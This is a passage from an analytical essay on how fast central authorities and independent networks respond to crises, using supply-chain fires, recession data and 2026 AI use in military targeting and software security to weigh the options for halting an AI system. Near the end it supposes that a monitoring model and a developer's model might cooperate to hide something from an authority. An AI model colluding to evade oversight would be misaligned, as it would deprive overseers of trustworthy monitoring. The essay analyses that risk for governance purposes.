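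Aisin could not tell these firms exactly what to do. Its expertise was in special-purpose machines, which the fire had wrecked, and the other firms had to use general-purpose ones. The drawings left out details that a beginner needed, and Aisin could give each firm only one special drill. The firms therefore worked out their own methods. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, finished the first valve two days before Denso, which had 56,500. A workshop with six employees made its own drills.

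| Date (February 1997) | Valve production | Toyota's assembly lines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 | Koritsu Sangyo finishes its first valve | 20 of 30 lines stop |
| Tuesday 4 | Koritsu Sangyo starts volume production | Almost all plants close |
| Wednesday 5 | Denso starts volume production | Almost all plants stay closed |
| Thursday 6 | Taiho Kogyo, an engine-parts maker, starts | Two plants reopen |
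| Friday 7 | Kayaba, a maker of shock absorbers, starts | The other plants reopen on a single shift |
| Monday 10 | Toyota presses Denso to make more | 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day |
| About Monday 17 | Aisin itself still makes under 10% of the valves | The planned 15,500 vehicles a day |

Assembly stopped almost completely for only two days, although repairs to Aisin's machines took until mid-March. The simple model of five bodies does not quite fit this case, because the speed of recovery depended on neither the fastest firm nor the slowest. Denso at first made 1,600 valves a day, only about 5% of Aisin's normal output, so no firm could have restarted Toyota alone. But a firm that took a week to begin did not delay the others.

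### What Aisin and Toyota did centrally

Aisin asked its customers which of more than 100 types of valve they needed first, and divided the work among the firms. It supplied metal, ran an office that bought drills for everyone, and did the final assembly, inspection and delivery. It also held meetings where firms could share solutions, many of which came from Denso. The firms did not have to adopt them, and Taiho rejected five of six suggested design changes because they did not suit its machines.

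Toyota made some valves in its own workshops and kept at least 300 staff at Aisin throughout the first three weeks. It could have demanded priority over Aisin's other customers, such as Mitsubishi, but chose not to. Firms started work without any agreement on payment. Aisin later covered their direct costs, and Toyota gave its main suppliers a bonus worth 1% of their sales to it that quarter, more than 15 billion yen in total.

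The firms' cooperation was less voluntary than it looked. Many were losing millions of yen a day while Toyota's plants were closed, and a firm that refused to help might have lost future contracts. Toyota could not legally order an independent company to make valves, but its buying power had much the same effect. Toyota used that power mainly to get firms to take part, and left most technical decisions to them.

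Closer control from the center would probably have slowed the recovery. Aisin installed 250 extra telephone lines and 300 mobile phones within days but still could not handle all the calls. On the first evening, someone gave a Taiho director the wrong information about which part was in short supply. If firms had waited for detailed instructions, they would have started later.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet conducted their interviews about seven weeks after the fire, with managers who had reason to be proud of the result. The valve was also an old design with few secrets to protect. The problem was easy to detect, since Taiho's managers heard about the fire on the radio, so the case is evidence about execution more than about escalation. Isuzu and Suzuki escaped disruption partly because they had three to five days' stock and could switch to models that did not use the valve. Perrow's critics recommended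 this kind of slack, but it would have cost Toyota money every year, and none of the companies interviewed planned to give up just-in-time production.

### A ten-minute fire in New Mexico

On the evening of March 17, 2000, a lightning strike caused a fire at a Philips chip factory in Albuquerque. Workers put it out within ten minutes, but smoke and water contaminated millions of finished chips. Two rival mobile phone makers, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, together bought 40% of the factory's output.

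Mukherjee's *The Spider's Strategy* (2008) tells Nokia's side of the story from interviews with its managers. A production planner near Helsinki noticed that some routine information from Philips had not arrived and reported it. Philips telephoned on March 20 and predicted a delay of about a week. Tapio Markki, who bought components for Nokia and had once worked for a chip company, expected a longer one. He told his superiors, including Pertti Korhonen, the head of operations for mobile phones. Nokia began checking on the five affected parts every day instead of every week.

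On March 31, Philips admitted that it needed more time. Nokia put three teams to work. One, guided by Korhonen and helped by Nokia's chief executive, pressed Philips's top managers until they rearranged production at factories as far away as Shanghai. A second redesigned some of the chips so that other plants could make them. The third looked for other manufacturers, and two existing suppliers responded within five days.

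Ericsson received the same telephone call but took Philips's estimate at face value. *Nokia's Supply Chain Management* (Walker and Wilson, 2012) reports that the technician who took the message did not tell his supervisors until early April. Mukherjee writes that Ericsson understood the danger by the end of March, but that the head of its phone division did not get involved until early April. On either account, about two weeks passed before a senior manager acted on the warning. Chip makers everywhere were already working at full capacity, and Ericsson had few options left.

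Nokia lost no phone production. Ericsson fell about 7 million phones short, according to its company history, *The problem with mobile phones*. In July, Ericsson blamed the fire and component shortages for a $200 million quarterly loss on phones and expected them to cut its earnings for the year by $333 million to $445 million. The following year it agreed to merge its phone business with Sony's.

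Ericsson's phone business was probably already weak before the fire made it much weaker, although popular accounts often treat the fire as the cause of the company's retreat from phones. The phone division lost 24 billion kronor in 2000, about six times the upper end of the July estimate, and half of that was restructuring costs. CNNMoney (2000) reported in July that Ericsson also blamed a worsening mix of products. In October its board was still asking for phones with longer battery life and built-in aerials.

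### Why Nokia was faster

The chief executives of Nokia and Ericsson could both give orders to everyone below them, so a difference in central power does not explain the result. The firms differed mainly in how they passed the news up to senior management. Once it reached the top of Nokia, unified command was an advantage, because a purchasing manager acting alone could not have had chips redesigned on two continents or negotiated with the head of Philips.

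Nokia may have made its decisions only shortly before Ericsson did. Mukherjee's account suggests that the three teams started only after Philips's admission on March 31, days before Ericsson's phone chief got involved, although according to Ericsson's history, Nokia redesigned parts immediately. By then, Nokia's managers had been following the problem for 11 days and had routines for dealing with it, which the company had built over the previous five years. It used them on several components a year, most of which turned out to be fine, and these false alarms seem to have been an easy way to practice. Korhonen told Mukherjee that the fire had been "business as usual".

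Nokia's speed may also have hurt Ericsson. Philips had no spare capacity, so some of the chips it found for Nokia may have come at the expense of other customers. One company can therefore respond quickly without the whole industry doing so. An authority responsible for both companies might have divided the chips differently.

Ericsson became better prepared for supply emergencies after the fire, but some of that preparation later lapsed. Norrman and Wieland (2020), in *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time*, found that by about 2002 the company had a manager responsible for supply risks and detailed emergency plans. Over the next five years few emergencies occurred, key people retired, and departments drifted back to working separately. Later shocks, including the 2011 Fukushima disaster, revived the effort. Since 2008, Ericsson has had an online tool that can map the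 suppliers near an incident within minutes. When the researchers arrived at its Stockholm headquarters in June 2018, staff had already assessed the effects of an earthquake that had struck Osaka a few hours earlier. An AI emergency office that went years without an emergency could lose its readiness in the same way, unless it held regular drills or dealt with smaller incidents.

Nokia's skill did not carry over to every kind of threat, either. *The curse of agility*, a history of the company from 2003 to 2013, traces how several badly timed decisions worsened its position against Apple and Google and led it to abandon mobile phones. Responding to the smartphone took more than a fast chain of command because Nokia's leaders had to reconsider what they were making, whereas a missing chip was a familiar problem with a clear solution.

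### Plant managers in the Great Recession

Either side can find individual companies that support its argument, so a comparison of many firms is more useful. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared how manufacturers whose headquarters made most of the decisions and those that left more to plant managers fared in the Great Recession, the global downturn after the 2008 financial crisis.

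Executives have argued about this choice for at least a century. During the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at DuPont wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the crisis. Another wanted to give more power to the heads of its product lines, who could adjust to their own markets. DuPont chose to decentralize after months of debate and growing losses, but a central decision maker might have decided sooner.

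Aghion and colleagues used two surveys. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and France. They asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined the answers into a single score. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing. Sales figures were available for 1,330 of these firms. The second survey, by the US Census Bureau, asked similar questions, and the analysis used about 8,800 American plants from it. This survey asked managers in 2010 to recall how things had worked in 2005, so some answers may be wrong.

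The researchers measured how badly the recession had hit each industry by the change in its exports. In industries where exports had fallen, sales in the ten-country sample dropped by 8.2% a year at the more decentralized firms and 11.8% at the more centralized ones. Over three years, those rates would reduce sales by just over a fifth in the first group and just under a third in the second. The gap among American plants was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points a year. In industries where exports had not fallen, the two kinds of firm in the ten-country sample did about equally well.

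Decentralized and centralized firms had grown at similar rates before 2008, and decentralized firms did better in the recession even when compared with firms of similar size, management quality and workforce education. Among plants owned by the same company, those with more freedom also did better. These checks make it more likely that decentralization itself helped, rather than that decentralized firms were simply better firms. They can't prove it, because companies had chosen for themselves how much to delegate. The advantage disappeared after about five years.

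### Local knowledge against contested cuts

Aghion and colleagues set out two theories of how a crisis should affect the value of local control within a firm. On the *localist* view, markets change so quickly in a crisis that the knowledge of people close to customers becomes more valuable. This is Hayek's argument applied inside a company. On the *centralist* view, a crisis requires painful cuts, which headquarters has to impose because plant managers will resist them to protect their own projects and staff.

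Their model puts both effects in one formula. The gain from centralizing is

P × (1 − α) × k − C.

Here α is the chance that the plant manager's favorite project is also the most profitable one, and k is what the company loses if it isn't. P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results which project the manager chose, in time to correct a bad choice. C is the cost of getting those results. A crisis may raise k, because more is at stake when the manager and the owners disagree, and a higher k favors central control. But a crisis also makes results harder to interpret, which lowers P and favors delegation. If k doubles, centralizing becomes less attractive only if P falls by more than half, so theory alone can't settle whether a crisis favors centralizing.

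On sales, the main test, centralized firms did worse in the worst-hit industries, where they should have done better if contested cuts had mattered most. To see whether turbulence was the reason, the researchers measured how many products American factories in each industry had added or dropped. Decentralized plants had the greatest advantage where this turnover had increased most. Controlling for turnover reduced the link between exports and the benefits of delegation by about a quarter and left it statistically insignificant. Using swings in share prices to measure turbulence gave similar results. Turbulence therefore seems to explain at least part of the advantage.

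Another possibility is that the crisis ended the conflict, because managers who feared bankruptcy started doing what the owners wanted. The researchers tested this by adding measures of financial danger, such as a company's ties to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. The advantage of decentralized firms hardly changed, but only about 2,000 observations had the necessary data, too few to be conclusive.

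The benefit came mainly from letting plant managers decide on sales and new products, and much less from letting them decide on hiring and investment, where cuts are most likely to cause conflict. This leaves room for the centralist view, because ordering a company to halt an AI system is more like a contested cut than a change to a product line. The study is better evidence for giving local staff the freedom to investigate and adapt than for leaving an unpopular shutdown to the people who would lose from it.

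The study's broader claim about national economies is weaker. In a 2017 version, Aghion and colleagues attributed about 15% of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis to how decentralized their firms were. By the same calculation, decentralization explained almost all of the gap between France and the United States but virtually none of the gap between Britain and the United States. The abstract of the published version omits the claim.

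### Shared owners and distant victims

The plant managers in the study worked for owners who could dismiss them and who mostly wanted profit. Courts, agencies and rival AI companies have no common owner and often want different things. Even the most decentralized plant in the sample was therefore more like a branch office of a central authority than a pluralist check. The study also measured sales over three years, whereas an AI emergency might last days.

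Toyota's suppliers are a closer match because most were separate companies, but they all lost money until Toyota's plants reopened. AI developers might instead gain customers when a competitor has to shut down a model, as Nokia gained market share in 2000. So developers would probably need a stronger reason to help one another, such as a promise of compensation or a legal duty.

Companies also bear much of the harm from their own mistakes. Ericsson's delay hurt mainly its own shareholders and workers, so it had a strong reason to act quickly, but it still didn't. An AI developer whose delay would mostly harm strangers has less reason to hurry. The clearest danger to strangers in these cases was a faulty brake valve, and the companies kept a central check against it. Aisin let about 70 firms make the valves but planned to inspect every valve itself before it went into a car.

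## AI tools in central command and in distributed defence

After the 1997 fire, Aisin could not answer all its telephone calls. Federal Reserve staff spent more than seven months drafting one agreement with SVB. AI can now do much of this reading, sorting and drafting within minutes. If AI shortens delays more for central authorities than for networks of independent bodies, or the reverse, past crises will be a poor guide to which will respond faster in future ones.

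Two uses of AI in 2026 offer an early comparison. The US military used it to choose targets in a war with Iran, under a single chain of command. Companies and volunteers used it to find and repair software flaws, with nobody in overall charge.

### What faster processing leaves behind

Any delay consists of *processing* (gathering information, analyzing it and preparing options) and *authorization* (getting permission or agreement to act). Suppose, for illustration, that a response takes 10 days, 8 for processing and 2 for authorization. If AI makes processing ten times as fast but authorization takes just as long, the total falls to 2.8 days. If processing originally takes 6 days and authorization 4, the total falls only to 4.6 days. Even instant processing would leave a delay of 2 days in the first case and 4 in the second.

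A single office probably resembles the first case and a group that needs everyone's consent the second, so AI may widen a central authority's lead over such a group. But a body with independent power to act needs hardly any authorization. If it spends 9.5 days on processing and half a day on authorization, AI cuts its total from 10 days to 1.45. The gain from AI depends on how much permission a response needs, so a central authority with many layers of approval could gain less than a network of independent bodies.

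AI may also speed up the hazard. A hazard that doubles every 2 days grows 32-fold during a 10-day response. If AI shortens the response to 2.8 days but makes the hazard double ten times as fast, the hazard grows about 16,000-fold in that time. To limit growth to 32-fold, responders would have to finish within a day. No improvement in analysis can achieve that while authorization takes two days.

Officials in that position will be tempted to shorten authorization too, although it is often the stage when someone checks the analysis.

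### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of a battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and proposes how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

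The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 within 38 days. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decisions, according to DefenseScoop.

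Some of this speed protected people. An Air Force general credited AI with warning American aircrews of Iranian threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Such warnings are useful even if they are sometimes wrong, because turning away from a threat that isn't there usually does little harm, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, including the 182 deaths reported by Iranian state media. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from press reports that rely on unnamed officials.

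American records still listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. Satellite images show that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth by 2017, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. But the analyst's digital tool had no link to the military's official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

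This failure of escalation began years before the war, and AI did not cause it. A second failure happened much closer to the strike. Military databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to two sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. American doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether commanders ordered one.

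A rough calculation shows how speed can leave little time for this kind of checking. Twenty people working nonstop through the first day could have spent 29 person-minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people could have spent 48 person-hours on each. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably prepared many targets long before, so the actual time per target could have been much higher. But Maven is attractive because it needs fewer staff, which also leaves fewer people who might have noticed a playground.

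According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Much of the published evidence supports the company. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* blames faulty historical data, probably made worse by cuts to civilian-protection staff. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that American strikes killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

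However, some press reports also blame over-reliance on AI. Even if the software processes a false record correctly, it can make the result worse by leaving people less time to question the record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions, and that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterward.

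The checking after Minab was much slower than the targeting. Within a week, two brief reviews indicated that American forces were responsible. But by early July, commanders had still not ordered the deeper intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources say Central Command, which ran the war, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, which other commanders could have used to avoid similar mistakes. An official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

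By September, the military and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that no rule requires the military to pause after grave harm to civilians, whereas a stock exchange must pause trading when share prices fall 7%.

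### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In software security, thousands of organizations can look for flaws without permission, but each program has maintainers who decide what goes into it. AI has sped up the search far more than the maintainers' work.

In 2023, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

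Anthropic announced a far more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

Most open-source projects lack a professional security team like Mozilla's. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. The figure was low partly because the discoveries were recent and because Anthropic was having people check serious findings before reporting them, to avoid swamping volunteers with false alarms.

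Curl is a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026 because worthless reports written with AI were exhausting his small team. In 2025, fewer than one report in 20 had described a real vulnerability. Yet Stenberg had praised a researcher whose AI tools led to about 50 corrections in curl. The tools helped when a skilled person filtered their output; otherwise, the maintainers had to do the checking.

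Accepting every AI-written patch that passes automatic tests could save maintainers time, but it would be risky because CrowdStrike's faulty update had also passed its tests. It would be safer to have a separate AI system attack each patch before a maintainer reads it. More paid maintainers would also help. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to review the patches.

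Even then, operators have to install the patches, which was already the slowest step before AI. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them use that information to build an attack within hours. If defenders find flaws faster but install patches at the old pace, slow operators may be in more danger than before.

### The companies that choose the defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was also good at writing attacks. In one test on Firefox's code, it produced working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for an earlier model. Anthropic instead gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

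This was a reasonable way to give defenders a head start. Many of the partners' products run on hundreds of millions of machines, so repairing them also protects people outside the program. But one company decided who could use the best available tool. A small software supplier or a national security agency outside the group had to hope that a partner would examine the code it depended on. Cisco and Juniper were in a similar position in 2014, when others received advance notice of Heartbleed and they did not.

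A network is less pluralist than it looks if its members can act independently but depend on tools that a few companies control. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when the safety filters of commercial models blocked its requests for help with its investigation. The federal directive the month before had made Mythos 5 unavailable to every user within hours, including anyone who relied on it for defence.

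OpenAI also gives vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions on security work, so a defender whom one company rejects can apply to the other. Open-weight models are another option, as they were for Hugging Face, though attackers can download them just as easily. An independent panel with published criteria could also decide who gets access, but it would have to work quickly, or it would become another stage of authorization.

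### Speeding up agreement itself

If authorization still causes delay after AI has sped up the other steps, AI might reduce that delay by helping people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI can do this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his work on public debate.

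Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that won this simulated election. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms rather than repeating only the majority's view.

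This is encouraging but only loosely related to an emergency. The human mediators were not professionals, so 56% is a modest advantage. The main results were about how much people agreed, not how quickly. Participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement, whereas an agency that approves a shutdown may face lawsuits or blame. A system that searches for wording everyone can accept may also produce something too vague to serve as an order.

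AI would probably help most when officials disagree because they have different information. It could show each agency the same evidence, list the points in dispute and draft a legal case for the shutdown within minutes. In March 2023, FDIC lawyers did something similar by circulating their draft early. If these tools halved the 4 days of authorization in the second example, the total would fall from 4.6 days to 2.6, slightly less than the total in the first example.

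AI can do much less when one party objects because it expects to bear the cost. Better wording will not persuade a company that stands to lose a billion dollars from a shutdown. Compensation or a legal deadline is more likely to work, and officials can arrange both before an emergency. AI could help them prepare by simulating hundreds of incidents and recording where agencies disagreed, so that they could settle those disputes and set triggers in advance.

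### Can AI bring local knowledge to the center?

AI may also weaken the older case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig revisit Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. In their view, this knowledge is hard to use centrally because much of it is hard to write down and the center could not process it all.

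AI lowers both obstacles because it can learn from recordings of skilled people at work and read far more reports than any staff. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom used an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant raised their productivity by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced, apparently because it passed on what the best workers did.

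Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favor larger, more centralized organizations. They argue that when essential knowledge exists only in a worker's head, it makes sense to give that worker some control over the business or machine, because nobody else can use the knowledge as well. That reason weakens once an AI system holds the knowledge, and control can move to whoever owns the system.

Their argument has some force in an emergency. In early January 2020, Wuhan's hospitals could not report cases without the approval of local officials who had reasons to delay. An AI system that read laboratory records directly could have alerted Beijing without asking them. But the same system could as easily have alerted several bodies, so AI that gathers local knowledge does not have to serve only the center.

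Minab is a harder case for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The analyst had already recorded local knowledge digitally, but the record did not reach the people choosing targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that the main obstacle to wider military use of such tools is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could reply that this problem is temporary, and they would probably be right about this one building that a better system would have linked the analyst's note or compared the target with a public map.

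*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI can reinforce an authoritarian ruler's mistaken assumptions. An AI system learns from data that earlier decisions helped to create. If police patrol one district heavily, they record more crime there, and a system trained on those records will send them back. In a democracy, journalists, courts and voters may eventually expose the error. An authoritarian ruler has silenced many of these critics and may take the system's output as objective evidence when it reflects the ruler's own assumptions.

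This objection is about feedback more than computing power, so faster machines would not resolve it. It also applies to a central office within a democracy if people there fear giving bad news. In 2025, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources say leaders held back the full review of Minab partly to avoid another such episode. If they are right, a decision unrelated to AI left Maven's designers with less evidence to learn from.

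Farrell, Newman and Wallace may be too pessimistic about what rulers can learn. A government can test its systems against satellite images, foreign statistics or random inspections, none of which depend on frightened subordinates. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write mainly about firms, which lose money when their information is wrong. A national AI authority would have no such regular test. It might go years without an emergency and then discover that its information about the industry was wrong.

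Their arguments apply to different stages of a response. AI could make a central authority much better at collecting and sorting warnings that are already recorded somewhere. It would help less with warnings that people are afraid to write down or that leaders do not want to read.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Both arrangements become more fragile if their members depend on the same few AI models. Shared mistakes can lead five bodies to miss the same real danger or to agree on a false halt. If each body misses 10% of dangers, all five miss the same one once in 100,000 times when their mistakes are independent, but about once in 20 when half of each body's misses come from a model they share. In the second case, the five bodies together give little more protection than a single observer that misses 5% of dangers.

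Buying AI tools from different companies only partly protects against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This may be because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods.

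A shared model can do harm even when it is the best one available. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that employers can make worse hiring decisions overall if they all adopt the same screening algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. Each employer gains by switching, but together they lose the benefit of a second opinion. Agencies that choose monitoring software separately could likewise all settle on the same product and do worse overall.

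A central authority runs a similar risk if the model that gives it advice also checks that advice. Central Command now relies on Maven both to help find targets and to flag doubtful ones. The authority would also be at risk if it used a developer's model to monitor that developer's systems, because the two might share a weakness or, in the worst case, cooperate to hide something. An attacker who secretly altered the model could mislead the authority and every independent body at the same time.

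Using different sources of information may matter more than using different models. At Minab, another company's model using the same database would probably have made the same error, while the original model might have caught it if given a recent satellite image. Central Command has since added more public information to its targeting process, which is cheaper than adding a second system like Maven and may be a better safeguard.
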